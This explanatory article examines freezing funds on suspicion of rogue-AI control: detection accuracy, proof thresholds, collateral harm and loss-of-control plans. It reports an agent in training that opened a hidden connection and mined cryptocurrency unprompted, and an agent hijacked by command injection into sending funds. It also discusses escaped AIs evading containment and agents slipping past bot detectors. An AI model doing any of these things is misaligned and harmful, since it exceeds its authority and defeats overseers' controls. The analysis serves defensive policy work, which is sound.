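# Collateral harm and false positives when funds are frozen on suspicion of AI control

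## What a freeze on suspicion of AI control is

A freeze is an order or technical block that stops funds from moving without changing who owns them. Banks, courts and governments have long used freezes against fraud, money laundering and terrorist financing. A freeze on suspicion of AI control would be a new use, in which someone blocks an account because an AI system, acting for no person or company, appears to be deciding where the money goes.

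The idea comes from AI safety research. An AI that pursued goals its developers never intended could use money for almost any of them, since money buys computing power, services and human help. Cutting off the money is therefore an obvious defense. But people and businesses also lawfully let AI software pay for things on their behalf, and a freeze made on suspicion can block their funds.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks, including payments, without a person approving every step. Its principal is the person or company it acts for, who is responsible for it. AI control of funds means that an AI decides how money is used. (Researchers also use "AI control" for methods of keeping untrusted models in check.) Many lawful agents control funds in this sense. A rogue AI, by contrast, pursues its own ends outside any principal's authority.

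### Freezes, holds, closures and seizures

A payment hold delays one transaction or one sum and leaves the rest of the account usable. An account closure ends the customer's relationship with the firm, which normally returns the balance. In a seizure, the state takes possession of the money, often as a first step towards forfeiture, in which the owner loses title to it. In a freeze, the customer still owns the money but cannot use it, so a company whose operating account is frozen may be unable to pay wages due the next day.

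Several kinds of body can impose these measures, and their reach differs a good deal.

| Who | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Hold a payment; freeze or close an account on its own books | Money that has already left for another bank |
| Payment firm | Hold a payout; suspend a user's balance | The user's accounts elsewhere |
| Crypto exchange | Freeze coins it keeps for customers | Wallets whose keys the customer holds |
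| Stablecoin issuer | Block its own token at any address | Other tokens at the same address |
| Court | Order a freeze or a seizure | Holders outside its jurisdiction |
| Sanctions authority | List a person or address, which obliges firms under its jurisdiction to block the property | Firms and networks beyond that jurisdiction |

Stablecoin issuers matter more in these freezes than their place in ordinary finance suggests. A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer keeps at the value of a currency, usually the dollar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), reports that payments over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web, are overwhelmingly made in stablecoins. The two largest issuers it names, Tether and Circle, can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions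 authorities ask.

*Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) explains how issuers freeze tokens. Each token runs on a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that records who owns what. The issuer controls a blacklist in the contract, and any address it adds can no longer send the token. In late October 2026, after a huge theft from the exchange Binance, apparently by North Korean hackers, Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million within hours. Ripple, a smaller issuer, froze about $40 million. Binance put the total across all issuers and networks at roughly $3 billion.

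There is some dispute over how far this power extends to crypto in general. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that blockchains remove the chokepoint that banks provide, so in general nobody can freeze an account or halt or reverse a transaction. It allows for exceptions at exchanges, at custodial wallets (where a company keeps the keys) and in stablecoins. The Binance episode suggests that these exceptions are broad. Ether has no issuer, yet the Security Council of the Arbitrum network, a committee that can make emergency changes, froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million. Bitcoin in a wallet whose owner holds the keys still cannot be frozen until the owner moves it to an exchange.

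### Agents that already hold and spend money

Freezing funds on suspicion of AI control needs thought because AI agents have money. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not expect software to carry out financial transactions with no human involved. Marino and Juels, who have updated their paper since 2025, collect a number of cases.

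The best-known example is Terminal of Truths, an agent whose crypto wallet held GOAT, a meme token (a coin whose price depends almost entirely on attention). The agent promoted GOAT, and the value of its holding rose above $1 million.

Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent created by the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, is an example of an agent sending funds by mistake. In February 2026 it tried to tip someone on social media about $100 but sent its entire holding of one token. Marino and Juels value the transfer at $450,000; the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, gives $441,000. According to Pash, as SolanaFloor reports it, a session crashed because a software tool's name was too long. The restarted agent still had its identity files and long-term notes but had lost the conversation that contained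 its wallet balance. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for around $40,000.

The case closest to the safety worry comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an agent called ROME, during which the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team took it for an ordinary security incident, perhaps a bad setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When the engineers matched the firewall's timestamps against the training logs, they found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining. No prompt had asked for either, and neither helped with the assigned tasks. The paper names no wallet and no sum earned, so the case is good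 evidence that an agent can turn to mining unprompted but weak evidence about AIs with funds of their own. ROME also had a principal throughout, which investigated its activity.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose an agent's account suddenly sends several large payments to addresses it has never paid before. The agent may be following its principal's orders. A firm moving its reserves or a trader changing strategy can produce this pattern. If the principal is a criminal, the agent is still following orders, and the problem is ordinary crime, for which fraud rules already exist.

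The agent may also be making a mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did. Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask crypto wallet, told the US standards agency NIST in March 2026 that an agent with real authority over money can do harm just by being wrong, without breaking any of its permissions. Such an error may therefore not trigger any access control.

A criminal may have hijacked the agent. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, a popular agent that sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had slipped instructions into its input (a command injection). Crypto Breaking (2026), a thinly sourced crypto news site, reports that the agent-wallet platform Bankr froze transfers in May 2026 after attackers exploited the trust between automated agents to obtain unauthorized signatures. Researchers traced about $440,000 to three of the attackers' addresses.

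The remaining possibility is a rogue AI. Marino and Juels use the term for an AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. Two similar labels are easy to confuse with it. Allen and colleagues write of "unstoppable autonomous agents", meaning agents that nobody can shut down, either because someone deployed them to persist or because they escaped from a restricted environment and copied themselves. Such an agent is not necessarily rogue, since a person who deliberately launches it and gives it orders is still its principal, even if that person is well hidden. A rogue AI on a rented server, meanwhile, might be easy to switch off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its class as systems that acquire, manage and spend resources, which could include an agent with a legitimate owner.

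The stated target of a freeze for AI control is only the rogue AI, because in every other situation some person owns the money or answers for the agent. The bank can call the principal, the principal can switch the agent off, and the police can look for the thief. With a rogue AI, there is nobody to call or charge, and the money may be keeping the system running.

A freeze can still make sense to protect the owner when an agent has blundered or a criminal has taken it over. Blockchain payments are final, so a freeze that comes an hour late is often useless. The freeze can end once the owner confirms what happened and asks for the money back, and in many cases a payment hold would be enough. Regulators have started to look at such cases without referring to rogue AI. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has told them to watch for agents that act beyond the user's "actual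 or intended scope and authority". That wording covers blunders and arguably hijackings.

A false positive is a freeze or alert that hits funds not under rogue control, and a false negative is a rogue-controlled fund that the search misses. Freezing a hijacked agent's funds is therefore a false positive, even though the owner may be grateful. An authority that reported such cases as successes against rogue AI would overstate how well its detector works.

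### Why researchers want fraud detection to look for AI

Blockchain addresses are pseudonymous, so the ledger shows a string of characters instead of a name. Marino and Juels add that it also doesn't show whether a human or an AI is acting. A rogue AI that raised money through routine trading would look like any other trader, and nobody could tell how common such AIs were or how strong the countermeasures should be. The same anonymity protects an agent's operator. Allen and colleagues point out that a bad reputation does little to restrain an agent with no identity attached, and that it forms only after the damage is done.

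Marino and Juels call for wallets and exchanges to monitor the accounts of known agents for harmful activity, and to search blockchains more widely for "signatures" that identify an AI's transactions, partly by adapting the fraud-detection systems that already scan for laundering and theft. Platforms that can freeze funds could also require evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, before allowing an anomalous payment, though Marino and Juels concede that an AI might trick people into approving it.

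This is a reasonable research program, but it falls at least one step short of what a freeze would need. A signature that reveals an AI at work does so equally in all four situations. If lawful agents vastly outnumber rogue ones, nearly every account the detector flags will belong to a lawful agent, however well the detector tells software from people. The proposal also has some internal tension. Marino and Juels warn against excessive controls and would confine theirs to AI agents, but that requires telling agents from humans, which they say pseudonymity prevents.

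Allen and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behavior. These at least respond to the agent's conduct and don't require anyone to determine who controls it. The survey does not explain how anyone could reliably detect and shut down an unstoppable agent on infrastructure where no single party can intervene.

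### Who a mistaken freeze can hit

A freeze first affects the principal, such as a business that lets an agent pay its bills. The business may find its working capital frozen because the agent did something unusual, or merely because it is an agent. The freeze then affects the business's staff and suppliers, who depend on payments that now cannot go out and may not know that the business uses an agent.

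A freeze can also harm other customers. Exchanges and wallet platforms often pool many customers' coins at one address, so blocking that address freezes all of those coins. Halting a whole platform also affects users whose agents nobody has attacked.

A freeze can also affect strangers who received a payment. Daodu notes that some of the wallets the issuers targeted after the Binance theft did not belong to hackers, and that a person can be blacklisted after taking tainted tokens in an ordinary peer-to-peer trade. If an issuer had blocked the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away, the block might have affected the recipient and whoever bought from him.

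A freeze can harm innocent people even when the suspicion is correct. Marino and Juels expect a harmful AI agent to buy from honest suppliers, such as sellers of computing power who don't know their customer is an AI. A freeze that extends to money the agent has already spent would reach those suppliers. A more accurate detector would not prevent this collateral harm, because the original suspicion was not a false positive.

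### No known case so far

As of early December 2026, no public record shows anyone freezing funds on the ground that a rogue AI controlled them. The Binance freeze targeted human thieves, and Bankr was responding to an attack on its users. Alibaba's engineers dealt with mining on their own servers and had no account to freeze. None of the banks that blocked AI agents in October 2026 announced finding a rogue AI's money.

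This silence is hard to interpret. Perhaps no rogue AI has yet held enough money for anyone to notice. Or a firm may have already frozen such an account and filed it under fraud, because its systems are built to detect fraud and it had no way to tell the difference. Even the Alibaba team first suspected an intruder, and they had full access to the machine and its logs, while a bank would have had little more than the payments.

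Any estimate of how often freezes on suspicion of AI control would go wrong therefore has to start from freezes aimed at people, which probably go wrong less often. After the Binance theft, the issuers could trace stolen tokens between addresses on a public ledger, but no ledger records whether a person or an AI decided on a payment.

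## How much evidence a freeze should need

Whoever freezes accounts on suspicion of AI control will sometimes be wrong, so they have to decide how much doubt to accept. In principle the answer depends on two costs. Call the harm from a wrongful freeze H and the loss that a rightful freeze prevents B. If the probability of rogue control is *p*, a freeze saves B with probability *p* and costs H with probability 1 − *p*. It does more good than harm when

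*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H, which is the same as *p* > H/(H + B).

An account should be frozen only if the probability that a rogue AI controls it exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much a wrongful freeze costs and how much a rightful one saves. If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrongful freeze costs $20,000 and a rightful one prevents a loss of $1 million, the threshold is just under 2 percent.

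Lawyers rarely set standards of proof this way. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, complains that courts and textbooks give almost no reasons for the usual standards, such as "more likely than not" in American civil cases. In medicine, he points out, nobody would require a 50 percent chance of disease for every treatment. A vitamin with no side effects may be worth taking on a slim chance of benefit, while a dangerous cancer treatment makes sense only when tests leave little doubt. Kaplow also questions the common view that high stakes call for stronger proof, because high stakes make both kinds of error worse. In the formula, doubling both H and B leaves the threshold unchanged.

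H and B are both easy to get wrong. H has to include the harm to everyone a mistaken freeze affects, not only the account's owner. It is also an average over different kinds of mistake, some of which, such as freezing a hijacked agent's funds, may help the owner. B includes only the benefit that would not have occurred without the freeze, minus any harm to the rogue AI's honest suppliers.

### An invented example: ten rogue accounts in a million

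The numbers in this example are invented. AI agents run 1,000,000 accounts, ten of which are rogue. The base rate, the share of examined accounts that are under rogue control, is therefore one in 100,000. An authority can screen the accounts with a loose or a strict test, and it freezes every account the test flags. Each wrongful freeze costs $20,000.

| | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
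| Rogue accounts caught | 95% | 60% |
| Lawful accounts wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Rightful freezes (on average) | 9.5 | 6 |
| Wrongful freezes | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Precision (share of flagged accounts that are rogue) | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Net benefit if B is $10 million | $75 million | $59.8 million |
| Net benefit if B is $1 million | −$10.5 million | $5.8 million |

The loose test sounds excellent. It misses almost nothing and errs on only one lawful account in a thousand. Yet more than 99 percent of its freezes hit somebody innocent, because lawful accounts outnumber rogue ones by about 100,000 to one. (How close any real detector comes to these error rates is a separate matter, and an uncertain one.)

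Even so, the loose test is the better choice if each rightful freeze prevents a $10 million loss. Compared with the strict test, it catches 3.5 more rogue accounts but wrongly freezes 990 more lawful ones, which costs $19.8 million. The loose test remains the better choice as long as each rightful freeze prevents a loss of more than about $5.7 million.

A test's overall precision can exceed the threshold even when some of the accounts it flags should not be frozen. Suppose B is $3 million, which puts the threshold at about 0.7 percent. The loose test's precision of 0.9 percent exceeds this, and the test yields a net benefit of $8.5 million, but the strict test yields $17.8 million. If the loose test flags everything that the strict one flags, only about 0.35 percent of the extra accounts are rogue, which is below the threshold. An authority should therefore apply the threshold to the weakest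 case it freezes. Kaplow similarly analyzes which cases a slightly lower threshold would add.

The rule can also be written in terms of the evidence alone, as *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) does for a range of legal standards. A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up for a rogue account than for a lawful one. A flag from the loose test has a ratio of 950, and one from the strict test 60,000. To justify a freeze, the ratio must exceed H/B multiplied by the number of lawful accounts per rogue one. This threshold is 200 if B is $10 million and 2,000 if B is $1 million, so a flag from the loose test justifies a freeze only in the first case.

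The maker of a detector can measure how often it flags known lawful accounts, but those measurements don't reveal the base rate, which nobody currently knows. If only one account in the million were rogue, the loose test would produce a net loss of $10.5 million even with B at $10 million, while the strict test would still produce a net gain of $5.8 million. An authority that is unsure of the base rate therefore has a reason to prefer the strict test.

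Outside information can help more than a better detector. Suppose an AI company reports that one of its models has escaped, and investigators narrow the search to 1,000 accounts, one of which is rogue. The same loose test would then have a precision of about 49 percent. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow finds that the best standard of proof differs between general monitoring, random audits and investigations that follow a known harmful act. A freeze after a confirmed escape should likewise have different rules from a freeze after a routine sweep, even if the software raises the same alert.

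### Catastrophic stakes

Some people who worry about rogue AI will find this too cautious. If a rogue AI could do $1 trillion of damage and H is $20,000, the threshold is one in 50 million, so even the faintest suspicion would seem to be enough to justify a freeze.

This argument is partly right. Kaplow accepts that the threshold should be very low when the possible harm is great, and notes that an examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. If good evidence pointed to a particular account and the danger was serious, it would be foolish to wait until rogue control was more likely than not.

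Taken literally, though, the argument can justify freezing accounts without any evidence. In the invented example, an account picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of being rogue. Once B passes about $2 billion, that chance exceeds the threshold, and the formula favors freezing all million accounts without testing any of them. The direct cost would be about $20 billion, at $20,000 per lawful account. The true cost would probably be much higher, because the $20,000 estimate applies only when the rest of the economy is working normally, and businesses whose accounts are frozen at the same time can't pay each other.

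The weak point is the value given to B. The trillion dollars is all the damage the AI might do, while B is only the part that freezing one account prevents. If the freeze lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in 100,000, B is $10 million, which the table above covers. The share of damage prevented may be smallest for the most dangerous systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects a sophisticated rogue AI to anticipate attempts at containment and prepare countermeasures. Such an AI would be unlikely to keep all its money in one account.

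A freeze might achieve much more early on. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI has escaped but before it has spread, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. If it is renting those computers, blocking the account that pays for them could make a real difference. So a large B is most plausible for a freeze soon after a known escape, when the evidence is also likely to be strongest.

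Wrongful freezes also accumulate. If the authority ran the loose test every month and its errors fell on different accounts each time, it would wrongly freeze about 12,000 accounts a year, at a cost of $240 million, but it could catch the same ten rogue accounts only once. Each sweep would still look cheap compared with a trillion dollars.

Nobody can tell a one in 50 million chance of rogue control from a one in 5 billion chance, so a threshold at that level would not restrain anyone. High stakes can justify a threshold of a few percent, or well below one percent for a brief hold, but something about the particular account should still set it apart from the rest.

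### Collateral damage in loss-of-control plans

Several researchers have written about how governments should respond if people lose control of an AI. In their plans, they allow for collateral damage far worse than frozen bank accounts, but they write little about money.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme measures: detonating nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer thinks none of them is likely to be reliable. He asks whether the pulse would hurt the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it would hurt humanity's ability to keep responding. The same question applies to a mass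 freeze, which could cut off businesses that defenders need while the AI pays for what it wants some other way.

The paper is less useful for setting thresholds, because Vermeer assumes someone has already established that a rogue AI exists and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. He also considers only technical measures with global reach, which excludes financial measures.

Gruetzemacher comes closer to a decision rule. He sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 covers local steps, up to disrupting a single data center. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 covers widespread emergency shutdowns, including of electric power, and here he accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. He suggests that the damage needed to trigger each class should roughly equal the damage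 its measures would cause.

That rule compares two amounts of damage and leaves out probability. If the threatened loss only equals the harm from the response, the formula requires the threat to be more than 50 percent likely. Gruetzemacher does ask for extremely confident verification before any Class 2 measure, and warns that automatic triggers generally don't suit that class because a false positive would be so destructive. But he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly, and he leaves methods of detection and verification to others.

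He proposes to target five kinds of infrastructure: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. He mentions in a footnote that a rogue AI may control monetary assets, but he does not list freezing them as a measure. By his definitions, a freeze on one account would presumably fall in Class 0. A freeze on every account run by an agent would be hard to classify, because it would leave the infrastructure running but could stop many businesses from paying to use it.

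*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. They responded to a huge cyberattack, which in the second half of the exercise turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI were often incompatible. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. They also wanted ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, and more information about the social and economic side effects of emergency measures. The organizers had invited people from the Treasury, but the report does not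 list freezing funds among the steps that make sense in every case.

The players' problem with attribution also applies to freezes. Isolating a data center protects it whoever the attacker is, but a freeze meant for a rogue AI makes much less sense if the account turns out to belong to a company with a badly configured agent.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also find no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend that governments track computing resources and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, but their summary does not mention freezing money. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This is the best argument in these plans for paying attention to funds early.

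Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, worry that vague definitions of "loss of control" will encourage false alarms. They would rather limit AI systems in advance, by giving each one only the permissions its task requires. For money, this would mean spending limits, which reduce B. An agent that can move only $5,000 without approval can't do much direct financial damage before somebody notices, so there is less reason to freeze its account on thin evidence.

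### How long a freeze lasts

The harm from a wrongful freeze depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo its effects. A business that loses access to its money for a day may have to explain a few late payments, while one that loses access for two weeks may miss payroll. The business gets its money back when the freeze ends, but that won't bring back employees or customers who have left. Harm tends to jump when a bill falls due or the cash runs out, and a small firm with little in reserve reaches that point first.

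Short holds need much less evidence. In the invented example, where B is $1 million, if holding an innocent customer's payments for one day costs $200 instead of $20,000, the threshold falls from about 2 percent to 0.02 percent. The loose test, which was a terrible basis for long freezes, becomes a reasonable trigger for a one-day hold.

The hold is useful only if the authority gathers new evidence during that day. If it just runs the strict test on the held accounts, it freezes the same six rogue accounts and ten lawful ones, and spends another $200,000 on holds. But suppose that calling every principal exposes nine of the rogue accounts and still leaves only ten lawful ones frozen. The net benefit is then about $8.6 million, compared with $5.8 million for the strict test alone.

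The threshold should therefore rise the longer a freeze goes on, so evidence good enough for a hold on Monday may not be good enough to continue it on Friday. Prompt release can also protect people as much as accurate detection does. If harm grows steadily with time, halving the time it takes to release innocent customers reduces total harm to them by as much as halving the number of wrongful freezes.

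Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, since the account may be empty by the time the authority acts. This is a good reason to freeze an account quickly and briefly, but not to keep it frozen for months.

A brief freeze is harder to rely on against a rogue AI, which could wait for it to expire. Gruetzemacher distinguishes automatic "circuit breakers", which people can quickly reset after an accident, from measures against an adversary, which they should keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. By that logic, an innocent business's funds would stay frozen until it proved that no rogue AI was involved, and H would be very large unless the business could prove this quickly.

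### Chilling lawful use

The analysis so far is based on a fixed number of lawful accounts, just under a million. In practice, businesses that hear about wrongful freezes may decide not to let agents handle their money. Kaplow calls this chilling, and it is central to his argument.

He distinguishes between two uses of evidence. When a court punishes past conduct, the penalty matters mainly for its effect on what people do beforehand. Lowering the standard of proof deters some harmful acts and chills some harmless ones, so the best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it discourages and how much harm or good those acts would do. The probability that the particular defendant is guilty, which lawyers treat as the whole question, has almost no direct bearing on where to set the standard. When an authority regulates future conduct, for example by issuing licenses, its decision is more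 like a doctor's. It should weigh how common harmful cases are, how strongly the evidence points to one, and what is at stake either way. The formula H/(H + B) applies to this second kind of decision.

A freeze is mostly a decision about the future, since it stops payments that nobody has made yet. But it also affects how people behave beforehand, which makes it what Kaplow calls a mixed case, where the benefits and costs of both effects count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loose test's 1,000 wrongful freezes deter 5,000 other businesses from using agents, and each loses $5,000 of value as a result. With B at $10 million, that $25 million loss reduces the loose test's net benefit from $75 million to $50 million, and the strict test becomes the better choice if it deters few businesses.

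Deterrence might offset some of this. Principals may supervise their agents more closely if carelessness can get their accounts frozen. Gruetzemacher also argues that credible containment could deter an AI from trying to take control. That is possible, but it assumes that the AI weighs the risk and has the option of behaving well, and there is no principal to punish if it doesn't. A chilling effect on businesses is more predictable, because it requires only that they want to avoid having their money frozen.

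Kaplow concludes that demanding stronger evidence can increase the number of mistakes. A stricter rule may encourage more businesses to use agents, and with more lawful accounts to screen, total wrongful freezes could rise even though each business faces a lower risk. A loose test can likewise reduce wrongful freezes by driving lawful users away. If half the lawful users in the example gave up on agents, the loose test would cause only 500 wrongful freezes and its precision would double to about 1.9 percent. The authority could report this as an improvement, although the test would be no better and half a million lawful accounts would be gone.

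### Penalties for missing a rogue AI

The threshold described so far is the one that would be best for society. A bank has its own costs, so it may choose a very different threshold.

Suppose a wrongly frozen customer costs the bank $200 in lost business, while missing a rogue account brings a $1 million fine. The bank's own threshold is 200/(200 + 1,000,000), or about 0.02 percent. If H is $20,000 and B is $1 million, the right threshold is about 2 percent, so the bank will freeze accounts at about a hundredth of the probability it should require. These numbers are invented too, but the same imbalance appears whenever the bank bears most of the harm from its misses and very little of the harm from its wrongful freezes.

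*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) studies a similar problem in money laundering. Banks send the authorities confidential reports of possible crime, called suspicious activity reports. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and then receives an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. The bank decides whether to file a report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank only if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank failed to report, so a needless report brings no fine.

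If fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports the ones that look suspicious, so the government knows where to look. But if fines are too high, the bank reports everything to be safe, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has still spent money on monitoring and reporting. Prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first, then fall back to their original level.

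Takáts also finds that the best fine for failing to report a crime is lower when the crime is more harmful. A government that is more worried about a crime investigates it more, so a bank that fails to report it is more likely to be found out. Unless the fine is lowered, the added pressure leads the bank to report everything. Legislators who fear a catastrophe from rogue AI will probably want heavy fines for banks that miss one, but in this model heavy fines combined with intensive investigation can make the banks' reports useless.

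Takáts supports the model with US data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and reports both rose steeply, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. This fits his theory but is far from proving it, because the series is short and much else changed in American law enforcement after September 2001.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure also improves reporting. But it means that a regulator can't assume that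 every increase in pressure leads to false alarms, and has to check how the quality of the alerts changes.

A needless confidential report mostly wastes investigators' time, while a wrongful freeze immediately harms the customer. Excessive penalties would therefore do more damage if banks responded to them by freezing accounts. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of false positives. The equivalent for freezes would be to make banks compensate customers whose accounts they wrongly freeze. If the bank in the invented example had to pay the full $20,000, its threshold would rise to about 2 percent, where it ought to be. If compensation were too high, however, banks would leave real rogue accounts alone.

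### Freezes as a weapon against rivals

A low threshold also helps people who want to hurt someone else, such as a competitor who could benefit from creating the little suspicion needed to freeze an account. Kaplow similarly argues that requiring stronger evidence makes it harder for police and prosecutors to abuse their powers against a regime's political opponents. If a government could freeze an opposition group's funds by asserting that an AI controlled them, it would have a convenient pretext, especially since the group would find the claim hard to disprove.

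If a competitor would accuse a business whether or not its agent was rogue, the accusation has a likelihood ratio of about one and leaves the probability that the agent is rogue at the base rate. An authority that treated the accusation like an alert from a tested detector would freeze accounts that are no more suspicious than any other. It would also encourage more accusations by showing people that they work.

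Quick release helps less against deliberate false reports than against honest mistakes. A competitor may need only a two-day freeze if a contract is up for bids that week, and it loses nothing when the authority later clears the account. An authority can reduce the incentive to file such reports by giving little weight to evidence that an outsider with a stake in the freeze could have produced, and by making people who knowingly file false reports pay for the harm.

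## How accurately AI control and tainted funds can be detected

To justify freezing a rogue AI's account, a bank would need to know that software is operating the account, that the software is an AI agent, and that the agent has exceeded the authority its principal gave it. Researchers can often tell software from people, and in controlled tests they can identify particular AI agents. No known test can determine whether an agent is still acting within its authority. The bank would probably also use older methods, such as tracing, which links cryptocurrency to an owner or a crime, and the systems banks use to monitor for money laundering.

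### Telling software from people

On a blockchain, the main evidence is the pattern of transactions. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a classifier that separated bots from humans with about 83 percent accuracy. One useful clue was how an address alternates between activity and rest, since people have to sleep. More than half of the labeled addresses belonged to bots, so labeling every address a bot would also have been right more than half the time. An error rate of about one in six is far too high to justify a freeze, though it may be tolerable in a study of market behavior.

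Websites have more evidence, because they can record mouse movements, typing and technical details of the browser. But many of their detectors classify visitors only as humans or bots, and AI agents don't fit either category well. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors each misclassified between 30 and 39 percent of the agent sessions as human. The fourth identified every agent session, but it relied on features that the team considers coincidental, such as missing scroll events, and the team expects its success to be brittle.

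Ready-made defenses also let many agents through. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built test websites with different protections, including CAPTCHAs and computational puzzles, and sent six AI agents to them in January and February 2026. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defense when they ran on the model Sonnet 4.5. Some agents offer a stealth mode meant to hide them, but it often made them easier to detect because its changes to the browser's properties left inconsistencies.

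In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven AI agents against the free AI-blocking tools of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites. The tools fully stopped only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so the tools probably recognized it because it identifies itself. A bank that relied on this kind of signal would mostly freeze the accounts of customers whose agents identify themselves.

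### Telling AI agents from other software

Choudhary and colleagues solved their problem by adding a third category, "agent", to the detector's "human" and "bot". The detector then made no mistakes about agents in any of 30 training runs. It still identified every agent session when the team disguised the agent's movements, even by replaying mouse paths recorded from real people.

However, the detector mainly picked up signs of Playwright, the common automation tool Claude used to operate the browser, rather than signs of AI. Playwright does not produce the stream of small pointer and scroll events that a physical mouse does. The team had expected agents to be recognizable by pauses while the model processed, followed by bursts of activity, but the detector did just as well without the features designed to capture this pattern. An ordinary Playwright script might therefore look much like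 an agent. The experiment could not settle this because the team generated its bot sessions from statistical distributions instead of recording real bots. It also left out agents that send clicks through the operating system and so would not show the Playwright signature.

A high detection rate quoted alone can be misleading. In the same study, a detector that used only the straightness of the cursor's path flagged every visitor as an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but only a third of its flags were correct, which was the share of agents in the test data.

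*FP-Agent* tested a wider range of agents and compared them with human volunteers. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents through 1,000 trials each of booking flights, shopping and taking part in a forum, and 56 students contributed 546 trials of the same tasks. The agents were easy to recognize. Some pasted text into forms, others typed with gaps of a few thousandths of a second, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. A classifier that used behavior alone had an F1 score of 0.9994, and adding the browser's technical details raised it to 1. The F1 score combines precision with the share of real cases caught, and reaches 1 only if there are no mistakes.

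These scores fell on tasks the classifier had not seen in training. With behavior alone, F1 dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details kept it between 0.93 and 0.97, perhaps partly because the classifier had learned to recognize particular computers. The agents ran on a few machines belonging to the researchers or on their providers' servers, while the students used their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and humans may well have the same browser details in practice, though they did not in this data. A clear example is a customer who runs an agent in her own browser.

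Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on a local computer used the same internet address as its human user, and that agents working through Chrome opened encrypted connections in much the same way as a person using Chrome. They conclude that a combination of signals can still distinguish all six agents from humans. However, their human data came from manual visits on two of their own computers, which is very little evidence about how people in general look to a website.

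A detector that scores perfectly on a small sample could still cause many wrongful freezes. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which would be about 109 human trials. If a detector makes no mistakes in 109 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The loose test in the invented example above wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of lawful accounts. To show that a detector was as good as the strict test, which wrongly flagged 0.001 percent, someone would have to run it on about 300,000 lawful accounts without an error.

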